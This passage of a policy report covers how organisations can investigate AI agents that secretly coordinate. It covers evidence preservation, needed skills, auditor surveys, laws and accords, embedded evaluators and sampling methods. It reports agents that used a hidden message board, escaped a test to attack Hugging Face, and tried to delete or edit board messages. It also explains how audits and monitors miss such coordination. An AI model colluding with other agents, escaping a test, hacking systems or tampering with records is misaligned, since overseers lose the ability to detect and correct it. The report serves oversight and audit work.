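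Critics also complain that agents were already using a message board when the period under investigation began, so the inquiry could not explain how the habit started. Some think the investigators should have withdrawn for this reason. The investigators reply that root causes were outside the agreed scope. The critics are right that the origins remain unexplained, but if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The transcripts also show how agents found the July board, which started from scratch on a rebuilt server, and began to work together.

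### A procedure for other cases

Preserving evidence comes first, because the normal response to an intrusion destroys some of it. OpenAI copied the July board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the server to alter the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages. They saw no attempt succeed, but they cannot rule out that one did. An organisation that suspects agents are using a hidden channel should pause them with their memory intact, copy the place where they communicate, close it, and only then start repairs. A copy made while agents are still writing could mix earlier and later states. If the agents used outside services, the organisation should ask the operators of those services to keep a copy before deleting anything.

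The logs should already record the agents' prompts and tools, but the organisation also has to keep a copy of the exact model each agent used. It can keep a dangerous model encrypted, as long as investigators can run it under supervision. The agents should not be able to access these copies or the logs.

Investigators can then select every transcript that shows contact with the shared board, including those of agents that seem to have done nothing wrong. They should trace each message on the board back to a transcript to find out whether any transcripts are missing. They should also look on the board for each message in the transcripts, to find any that an agent deleted or never managed to post.

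Next, investigators have to rule out other explanations for the agents' behaviour. For example, the agents on OpenAI's board shared a mistaken belief about the scorer, but they had drawn it from the ExploitGym paper, so the shared belief does not show that they persuaded one another. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Explanation | What investigators would find | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
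| Same model or instructions | Isolated copies behave the same way | Restart the agents without the shared place |
| Common source | The agents had read the same document | Compare what each read beforehand |
| One-way influence | The reader changes course and the writer never reacts | Look for replies and later changes by the writer |
| Mutual coordination | Each agent adjusts to the other | Follow a whole exchange in both transcripts |
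| Error in the reconstruction | The link depends on one uncertain time or name | Shift the times by their likely error and see whether the link survives |

Restarting the agents is the strongest of these tests, but it can mislead if the new environment differs from the old one. Investigators should run the copies several times, both with and without the shared place, because a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

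In the final report, investigators should state separately how confident they are that agents exchanged messages, that the messages changed what the agents did, and that the agents knew they were breaking rules. In the Hugging Face case, it is practically certain that agents exchanged messages. The effect of those messages is well documented in the cases investigators traced from end to end. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the searches behind this finding covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it does not show how many of the 700 agents knew they were breaking rules.

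Numbers from AI analysts need wider margins of error than numbers a person has checked, and the report should label which are which. It should also list the questions left unexamined. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to read much of the analysis from their searches for team structures and large joint projects. An organisation worried about hidden coordination would probably want to read that analysis first.

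## The skills required and who has them

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed to understand computer security, statistics and AI models, and hardly anyone learns all of this in one job. SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, divides responsibility for AI governance and assurance among engineering, operations, governance and independent oversight. An organisation therefore needs a team whose combined skills cover the work, and the tasks are a better guide to hiring than job titles.

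### From tasks to skills

In the table, "evidence" means that an incident or investigation in 2026 showed that organisations need the skill, and "inference" means that only laboratory results suggest they do. The entries on what each profession lacks are inferred from how people in these jobs usually work.

| Task | Output | Knowledge needed | Closest profession | What it usually lacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
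| Record agents' interactions | A graph of who could have read what, with its gaps marked | Logging, identities, clocks, storage | Data engineer | Practice in preserving evidence | Evidence |
| Test for links between agents | An estimate with a margin of error and a list of other explanations | Statistics, causal inference | Statistician | Knowledge of how alike copies of a model are | Evidence |
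| Examine prices and bids | A comparison with competitive behaviour | Economics of collusion | Competition economist | Experience with prompts and agent logs | Inference |
| Trace an intrusion | A timeline of accounts, files and systems | Security investigation | Incident responder | The habit of asking whether separate agents cooperated | Evidence |
| Look for hidden messages | A suspected code and a test of whether it changes the reader's actions | Steganography, linguistics | Forensic linguist or steganography specialist | Samples of a model's ordinary writing | Inference |
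| Read a model's internal states | A score with known error rates | Model interpretability | Machine-learning researcher | Practice in defending findings to outsiders | Inference |
| Explain what is normal | A list of innocent causes to check | The business process | Process manager or internal auditor | The ability to read agent logs | Evidence |
| Decide whether to stop | A timed decision with reasons | Risks, costs, who has authority | Duty manager | Practice with unproven cases | Evidence |

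OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports most of the "evidence" entries. Its agents shared credentials, so a data engineer would have had to tell them apart before anyone could draw a reliable graph from the package server's logs. Its security responders repaired the server without noticing that the agents were cooperating. The outside investigators needed statistics to estimate how many transcripts were missing, and an OpenAI researcher's help to recognise ordinary files.

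Knowledge of the business is easy to undervalue. Take a hospital group with two purchasing agents, each of which asks a supplier for a discount in about half of all weeks. Over 30 weeks they never ask in the same week. If they chose independently, this would happen with probability

$$(1-0.5\times0.5)^{30}\approx 0.00018$$

or about once in 5,600 tries. A statistician would rightly conclude that something connects the agents. An incident responder would find no intrusion and might close the case. A buyer who has worked there for years could explain that the ordering system blocks a second request in the same week. The data engineer should still check that the block was active for all 30 weeks, because a plausible explanation from an experienced colleague is easy to accept without looking.

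Detecting hidden messages between agents requires an unusual mix of skills in steganography, statistics and engineering. A specialist in steganography often knows what an unaltered image or file should look like, but an agent's note has no single correct wording, so the specialist needs to compare it with many notes that the same model wrote for the same task with no hidden message. Even then, a strange phrase is weak evidence until someone changes it and checks whether the receiving agent acts differently. That experiment requires a statistician and an engineer who can restart the agents.

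Competition economists and interpretability researchers are useful to fewer organisations. An economist has little to do at a company whose agents don't set prices, bid or divide up resources, and an interpretability researcher can't read a model's activations if the company only rents closed models. Every organisation that runs several agents needs the other skills in some form, although one person may well have two or three of them.

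### What surveys of auditors found

Most organisations would ask internal auditors and IT auditors to check this work. Surveys show that these auditors are short of relevant skills, although the questions were about AI in general or fraud, not coordination between agents.

ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs (ISACA, 2026). When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not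 know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

Some of these respondents may never need to shut down an AI system in their jobs. But anyone who has audited an organisation's AI systems should know whether a shutdown procedure exists, so the answers suggest that many organisations haven't had such an audit.

The closest measure of detection skill comes from the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*. Of 373 senior audit leaders, mostly in the United States, 62% said their teams were unprepared or only minimally prepared to detect fraud that uses AI. The obstacles they named included a lack of suitable tools (57%) and a lack of skilled staff (55%). About a third did not know whether anyone had tried such fraud on their organisation. They worried most about phishing and forged invoices. Auditors have dealt with older forms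 of both for decades, so they are probably no better prepared to detect AI agents that signal to each other through folder names.

Audit teams are also small. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), the average team had 7.7 full-time staff in organisations with up to 5,000 employees, and 72.8 in those with more than 50,000. Cybersecurity and other IT took up 17% of audit plans. If staff time follows the plan, a smaller organisation has the equivalent of about 1.3 people for all its technology audits, and a very large one has about 12. The largest financial firms average 320 auditors, and financial firms give these subjects about 20% of their plans, which would be 64 people. Across all sectors, 18% of teams lost staff in 2025.

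Both of the foundation's surveys had 373 respondents in the last quarter of 2025, and their question numbers fit together without overlapping. The two surveys probably come from one questionnaire, so they should not count as independent signs of a shortage.

Two other surveys had similar findings. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* reports that fewer than 30% of 213 audit leaders felt confident auditing AI-related risks, but Optro sells software to auditors and commissioned the survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Driven Social Engineering Top Cyber Threat for 2026, ISACA Survey Reveals* reports that 44% of respondents expected trouble finding qualified candidates for jobs in security, audit and related fields, while 18% thought they had a strong supply of talent.

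In ISACA's 2026 poll, 33% of respondents said their employer trained all employees on AI, up from 22% a year earlier. These courses have to suit everyone from sales staff to engineers, so they are unlikely to cover interaction graphs in much depth.

### Courses and certificates

ISACA also offers a certificate, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to the outline in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the 90 questions cover governance and risk, 46% cover AI operations and 21% cover auditing tools and techniques. Parts of this material would help someone investigate hidden coordination, especially the parts on access management, incident response, sampling and collecting evidence. A separate list of 23 skills includes evaluating the effect of AI on "system interactions, environment, and humans", which is the closest of them to this subject. The outline does not mention agents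 that communicate with or influence one another.

An employer cannot assume that someone with this certificate has studied the subject, though the course materials may go further than the outline and another body may already teach it. ISACA initially opened the exam to people who already held one of three auditing or accounting qualifications, and has since changed the requirements. The initial rule made the certificate more a way for auditors to learn about AI than for AI researchers to learn auditing, and a team needs both auditors who understand AI and AI researchers who can audit.

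The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people in the country work in AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. This figure covers every kind of assurance, so it does not show how many could investigate a group of agents. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills.

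The British government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studied what AI auditors need to know. They found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Existing job standards include many of the relevant skills but do not describe the combinations that auditors need. There is no clear route into the work, and a practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* says, "There's no university course for this."

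In June 2026 the UK set up a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to build a profession of AI assurance. A skills framework is due in the consortium's first year, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) welcomes the plan and acknowledges that, for now, people doing this work are largely working out how to do it themselves, with no agreed framework and no professional body to set standards. techUK is a trade association whose members sell and buy these services, so it has an interest in a recognised profession, but its description matches the government's.

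The consortium could include interactions between agents from the start and draw on existing work for its teaching material. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* works through failures and controls in three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A course could follow the same order, with a log for students to investigate at each stage.

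Public AI institutes have relevant experts, but most organisations cannot expect their help with a particular case. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, and does not cover assurance across the whole supply chain. Australia's government paid Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write its study of multi-agent risks, which suggests that governments sometimes have to buy in this expertise too.

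### Three ways to staff the work

A frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models, can afford a permanent team. Ten people would be a reasonable start, not counting the reviewers who check alarms around the clock. Eight could be split evenly among logs, statistics, security and interpretability. The ninth could be someone who knows the training and test runs in detail, and the tenth could lead the team and have authority to stop a run. The team could borrow economists and specialists in hidden messages from the company's research staff when needed.

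Such a team has the best access. It can read the agents' reasoning, record their activations and restart the exact models. But OpenAI probably had enough access and skill in June 2026, when its staff traced an alert to a message board and let the run continue. A permanent team helps only if such alerts reach it and its leader doesn't report to the people whose run may have to stop. The developer also knows little about its customers' businesses. If two customers' agents start quoting matching prices for roof repairs, the developer won't know what a roof repair should cost.

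A large deployer, such as a supermarket chain or a bank, can keep a small core team and call in specialists. The team needs someone who maintains the logs, someone who can do the statistics and recognise an intrusion, and a manager who knows the business and has the authority to pause the agents. A full-time economist would be idle most of the time. If there were four serious alarms a year and each took the economist five days, that would be 20 of roughly 220 working days, or 9% of a full-time job.

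The company should settle confidentiality, fees and access to data with specialists before it has a case, or it may spend the first week on contracts while logs are deleted. Specialists also see only what the core team sends them, so the team won't call the economist if none of its members recognises tacit coordination. Sending each specialist a few ordinary logs every quarter would be a cheap way to find out what the core team overlooks.

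A small deployer has to rely on its supplier for monitoring and on an outside firm for investigations. Many such companies have no internal auditors. The supplier may see patterns across hundreds of customers that no single customer could see, but it has little reason to disclose that its own agents are colluding. The outside firm is more independent, but it usually arrives after the event and can examine only existing records. Assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, and the UK government notes that some of their clients have no established practice for storing it.

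Even the smallest company should keep two of the skills in the table in-house: knowing what normal business looks like and deciding when to switch the agents off. It can buy the rest. Its contract should require the supplier to give each agent a separate identity, log reads as well as writes, and report unauthorised communication within a fixed time. A company that can't get these terms would do better to keep its agents apart and give them narrow permissions.

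The table compares what the three could realistically detect, judging by the access and skills each would have.

| What the agents do | Developer with a permanent team | Large deployer with a small core | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave notes on an internal service | Can detect it and trace the readers | Can detect it if the service logs reads | Depends on the supplier's logs |
| Hide messages in ordinary text | Best placed, but may still miss a new code | May notice odd decisions; needs help to find the code | Would probably miss it |
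| Match prices or bids without messages | Can find it in tests, but rarely knows customers' markets | Can detect it with cost records and an economist | Would notice only extreme cases |
| Coordinate with another organisation's agents | Sees its own side | Sees its own side, and more if a contract provides for it | Depends on the supplier or marketplace |
| Use an outside website | Can detect it from its own network traffic | Can detect it if the agents' traffic passes through its network | Depends on the supplier |

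### Whether AI tools can fill the shortage

Organisations short of skilled staff will be tempted to buy software instead. The Hugging Face inquiry is a good argument for doing so, since AI analysts did most of the reading. Auditors seem to agree, as 83% of audit leaders expect their teams to use more AI in the coming year, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

Audit teams so far use AI least in fieldwork, the stage at which they examine evidence and where AI would matter most for detection. Only 19% use it extensively there, compared with about 35% for planning audits and 35% for writing reports. These figures are from late 2025, and the tools may improve quickly. Even so, faster reading removes only part of the work. If a case takes 200 hours and 170 of those are spent reading, AI that did all the reading perfectly would still leave 30 hours of work, because someone has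 to choose the comparison, rule out innocent explanations and decide what to do. One team could then handle more than six times as many cases, but the remaining work needs the most experienced people, whom organisations can't find.

AI analysts also make mistakes, as that inquiry found, so somebody has to know the subject well enough to catch them. Junior staff normally learn the subject by doing the reading that AI would take over. An organisation that buys the tools should still have its trainees read some raw logs every month.

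Auditors' own agents can have the problem that auditors are looking for. In The IIA's *Internal audit upskilling for critical AI capabilities*, the practitioner John Romano describes agents that work together on an audit. One agent can check that a department's documents are complete and accurate before passing them on. If it wrongly approves a document, later agents may treat its approval as fact. Audit teams should record their own agents' exchanges as carefully as the exchanges they audit.

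The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund interfaces that let people explore a running population of agents and the relationships between them. These might ease the skills shortage more than another automatic detector would, because a process manager with no programming skills could use them to find out which agents had opened a certain file. The foundation also wants exercises in which one team uses a group of agents to try to defeat the controls and another team defends the controls. These would make good training for staff.

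AI tools will therefore probably make up for a shortage of readers and, in part, a shortage of programmers. They are much less likely to replace the economist who knows which comparison to make, or the manager who has to stop a profitable system because there is a 45% probability that its agents are coordinating.

### Testing whether someone can do the work

No certificate yet guarantees these skills, so employers need to test for them. In the Internal Audit Foundation's fraud survey, audit leaders most often named training as the priority, and the foundation suggests practical exercises in a controlled environment. The tests proposed below are similar, but they assess individuals and complement drills for the whole organisation.

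In the main test, a candidate receives a set of short logs and decides whether the agents in each one coordinated. Half the logs contain planted coordination, and each of these is paired with a similar log that has none. In one innocent log, for example, two agents approve refunds for the same 12 customers because both have read the same list of complaints. In the coordinated version, the agents have also read the list, but one puts customer numbers in its file names, and the other changes its decisions after listing the folder. Candidates must point to the entries that support each answer, so they get no credit for a lucky guess.

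The number of cases matters more than it might seem. If a candidate judges each case correctly with probability *q*, the chance of getting at least *k* out of *n* right is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{n-i}$$

| Cases | Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that someone with 80% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 2% | 94% |

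Ten test cases are too few, because a pass mark strict enough to exclude guessers would also fail most competent people. Thirty cases at 15 minutes each take seven and a half hours, which is a lot to ask of a job applicant but reasonable for someone who will investigate real incidents. The examiner should also include a few logs that don't contain enough information to decide the case, and mark these separately. The correct answer for these logs is that the evidence is insufficient, along with the name of the missing record.

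Candidates should be free to use AI tools, as they would at work. The examiner should then give the same logs to the tools alone. If the tools score as well as the candidate, they can handle this kind of task, and the candidate may add little to them. The examiner could also give the candidate an AI-written analysis with several planted errors, such as an invented difference between two groups of agents, and count how many the candidate finds by checking the raw log.

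Specialists need additional tests in their own subjects. An interpretability researcher could examine two probes with equally good scores and identify the one that reacts only to the wording of the agents' instructions. An economist could try to distinguish a real cartel's bids from those of firms that all face the same rise in fuel prices. A data engineer could examine a log with missing reads and a slow clock, and list the conclusions it can no longer support.

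Deciding whether to stop the agents requires a different kind of test. An alarm goes off at three in the morning, and the candidate has 30 minutes to decide, with an incomplete log and a colleague who insists that the run is nearly finished. Examiners should judge the decision by what the candidate knew at the time, and check whether the candidate saved the evidence and told the right people. In some versions, letting the agents continue should be the better choice, so that candidates don't learn to always stop them. Managers who can overrule the duty officer should take this test too.

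## How current audits compare

Even a skilled team can overestimate how much it would notice, so an organisation also needs someone outside the team to check its work. Internal auditors work for the organisation and report to its board. Certification bodies check its procedures against a published standard. Some laws will require AI developers to hire outside auditors. Outside evaluators test models and safeguards under contracts they negotiate with each developer. All of them could examine how agents interact, but very little in their rules requires it.

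### Internal audit and certification

Internal auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. The head of internal audit decides what to audit by assessing the organisation's risks at least once a year. The audit team must gather relevant, reliable and sufficient evidence, and must have or obtain the skills for each job. Auditors should have unrestricted access to the organisation's records and staff. An auditor at the insurer with four claims agents could therefore ask for the shared folder's log and get it the same day.

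Whether the auditor checks for coordination depends on the risk assessment. If the insurer's list of risks includes wrong decisions and data leaks but not coordination, the auditor can test both thoroughly and comply with every standard without ever comparing two agents' logs. The 2024 version of the institute's AI auditing framework helps auditors find out who is responsible for an AI system, what data it uses and what controls surround it, but it mostly treats AI systems one at a time.

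ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI, and companies can be certified against it. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns at least once a year for a smaller audit. Auditors examine the management system, meaning the company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs, which a company should keep at least while an AI system is in use. A company can leave out controls with a justification, and it chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers. A company could pass with a log that records writes but not reads, which would not show when one agent read what another had written.

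The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to addressing hidden coordination. Organisations that follow it monitor a system and its components in use, track unanticipated and emergent risks, involve assessors who did not build the system, and have a way to switch it off. However, the framework is voluntary and nobody certifies compliance with it. In August 2025 NIST proposed developing security controls for several uses of AI, including systems of multiple agents, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents. Both focus on security, identity and interoperability, so they will probably improve organisations' records more than their ability to judge whether two agents colluded.

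### Laws and the White House accord

Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to looking for systemic risks, and the tendencies they should consider include "colluding" with other AI models or systems. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. But it largely lets developers choose the tests, so a developer could give two copies of a model a private channel in a laboratory and never look at its own package server. The code doesn't apply to a bank that only deploys the model.

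Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, these large developers must publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors from 2028. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

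The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework. The framework has to cover the risk that models used inside the company get around oversight, and a thorough developer would include agents that do this together. But a developer that promises to review every unauthorised message between agents within a day could fail its audit by taking two days, while one that writes only about single models could pass without ever looking for such messages.

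The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer, but only if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. Two agents splitting invoices would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that the agents escaped, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack happened outside a controlled test.

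CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, who objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. They could probably check whether a developer kept its promises, but judging whether a detector would catch colluding agents is much harder, and few firms have the staff for it. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, or 0.6% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin.

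California's Assembly Bill 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make it easier to find an auditor and to exclude a dishonest one, but it would not show that an auditor can read an interaction graph unless enrolment included a test of that skill.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

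CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against for its first month. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

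The accord commits companies to keeping models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents left their first notes on the package server without breaking into anything. A company could reasonably count that as unintended access, but it could also decide that the accord covers only break-ins.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model for a short time before its release, but some have had broader access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

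Anthropic has made more progress. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The team has no access to customer data, so it is unlikely to see different customers' agents coordinating.

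This is a large improvement on the terms of a METR review published five days later. The reviewers had agreed to those terms before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own account cannot find a message board that the company has missed.

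OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal states, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests of model alignment.

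These terms fall short of what OpenAI promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and can refuse requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. But Transluce can disclose what OpenAI refused and send the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check would be important after OpenAI's handling of the June alert.

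None of the four descriptions mentions coordination between agents. METR's assessment comes closest to covering it, because METR can search the training run's transcripts for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the run. If agents in that run leave notes for one another, METR could find them. But an agent in a training run started the board on the package server, and agents in a hacking test later used it. A review confined to one training run might reveal only some of the users of a board like that. METR and OpenAI are also planning a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but in November they had not agreed on its scope.

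Access to staff may matter as much as access to transcripts. An internal team at OpenAI had seen the board in use in late May, and an evaluator who talked to that team might have learned of it well before the attack. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

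The companies' control over publication and money is a further weakness. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. One proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but also exclude the people best placed to notice coordination between agents from two developers.

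Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts only computing costs and workspace from OpenAI, which is better for its independence but hard to sustain at scale.

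Even with better terms, evaluators would still lack good methods. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigator Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged a lack of good ways to understand and oversee many agents working together. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, warns that results vary more as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents.

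In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance that would indicate how far an audit can be trusted. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A similar scale would be useful for audits of coordination between agents. A low rating could mean that the auditor tested agents one by one, and a high rating that the auditor traced exchanges between them.

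| | Internal audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Illinois audit | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The organisation's own auditors | A certification body | An independent third party | Research groups and firms the developer chooses |
| What they examine | The largest risks in the audit plan | The management system and selected controls | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Models, safeguards or both |
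| How often | The plan changes at least yearly; each system has its turn | Every three years, with yearly checks | Every year from 2028 | Before a release, or in pilots of weeks or months |
| Access | The organisation's records and staff | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Evidence of compliance | From a finished report to employee-like access |
| Interactions between agents | If the plan includes them | If the company treats them as a risk | If the framework covers them | If the agreed scope allows it |

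### Sampling agents in connected groups

Auditors rarely read everything, so they draw samples. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 randomly chosen invoices can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong, by the same calculation as for drills. This works because each invoice is right or wrong on its own.

An exchange between two agents is spread over two transcripts. If an auditor reads a random 5% of transcripts, the chance of having both sides of a particular exchange is

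$$0.05\times0.05=0.0025$$

or 0.25%. Suppose 1,200 agents include 200 pairs that secretly exchange notes. The auditor reads 60 transcripts and has about a 61% chance of not getting both sides of a single exchange. To have an even chance of getting both sides of a given exchange, the auditor would have to read 71% of all transcripts.

The alternative is to draw groups of agents instead of single transcripts. The auditor uses the interaction graph to group agents that could have passed information to one another, then draws some of the groups at random and reads every transcript in them. If the 1,200 agents form 300 groups of four, drawing 15 groups also means reading 60 transcripts. The table shows how likely each method is to capture every transcript involved in one scheme, if the scheme stays within one group.

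| Agents in the scheme | Random 5% of transcripts | Random 5% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 5% |

An auditor can improve a random sample by following links between agents. A random sample of 5% of transcripts contains at least one side of 9.75% of two-agent exchanges, but both sides of only 0.25%. If the auditor looks up every shared file that a sampled agent wrote or read, and then reads the transcript of the agent at the other end, the sample covers both sides of the full 9.75%. This is 39 times as many exchanges, though the auditor has to read more transcripts.

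Grouping agents by their links fails if one shared service connects them all. On OpenAI's package server, all 1,200 agents might have formed a single group. In that case, the auditor should ignore files the company provided, sample individual messages, and read the writer's and readers' transcripts around each one. Coordination without messages leaves no links, so the auditor has to group agents by what they compete for or decide on together. The four depots' bidding agents belong in one group because they bid for the same loading slots.

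Groups are a poor way to measure ordinary errors, because connected agents often make the same mistake. With *m* agents in each group, the uncertainty of an estimate grows as if the sample were smaller by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* measures how alike the agents in a group are, from 0 for no more alike than agents in different groups to 1 for identical. With groups of four and a *ρ* of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 60 transcripts are worth only 24 independent ones. Auditors should therefore keep a small random sample for ordinary errors and add groups for coordination.

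Auditors can also examine the riskiest groups more often. Suppose 10 of the 300 groups can move money. The auditor reviews all 10, then reviews another 10 chosen at random from the remaining 290 and finds unauthorised coordination in one of the second 10. The best estimate is that 29 of the 290 are coordinating, but with only one case the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 130. The auditor has good reason to investigate further but shouldn't put the estimate of 29 in the summary.

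### Authorities that already look for coordination

Competition authorities have looked for secret coordination between companies for decades, and they can demand records. Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report price changes to the Federal Cartel Office within minutes. Academics used these reports in a study that linked pricing software to higher margins at the stations. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could similarly require every participant to report prices and bids in one format.

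Authorities also have economists, data specialists and investigators who work together on cases. In Switzerland, the competition commission's staff screened road-building tender records and found suspicious bids in the district of See-Gaster. The commission opened an investigation in 2013 and fined eight firms about 5 million francs in 2016. A statistical screen can therefore lead to a successful case, but this one also needed searches and other evidence. The investigation took three years, while agents can finish a scheme in an afternoon.

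Many cartel cases start with a confession, because the first member to report a cartel can avoid the fine. Suppose a firm expects to earn *V* from a cartel and would pay a fine *F* if caught. The authority finds the cartel unaided with probability *p*, and the firm thinks its partner will confess with probability *r*. If being first means paying nothing, the firm should confess when

$$V<\bigl[r+(1-r)p\bigr]F$$

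With a profit of 5 million, a fine of 10 million and a 20% chance of detection, a firm that trusts its partner expects a fine of 2 million and stays silent. If it thinks its partner has a 50% chance of confessing, the expected fine rises to 6 million, more than its profit, so it should confess first. The United States made its leniency scheme more generous in 1993. Nathan Miller (2009) found that discoveries of cartels rose around that time and then fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if more cartels were caught and fewer formed.

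Leniency would not work well on agents. A fine means nothing to an agent, and copies of one model may all make the same choice, so distrust between partners is not a reliable way to get a confession. Rewarding agents for reporting collusion could also teach them to invent it. A company should give agents a way to report suspicious messages, but check each report against the logs. Leniency makes more sense for the suppliers and customers who own the agents. A contract could reduce the penalty for the first company to disclose that its agents took part in a scheme and hand over their records.

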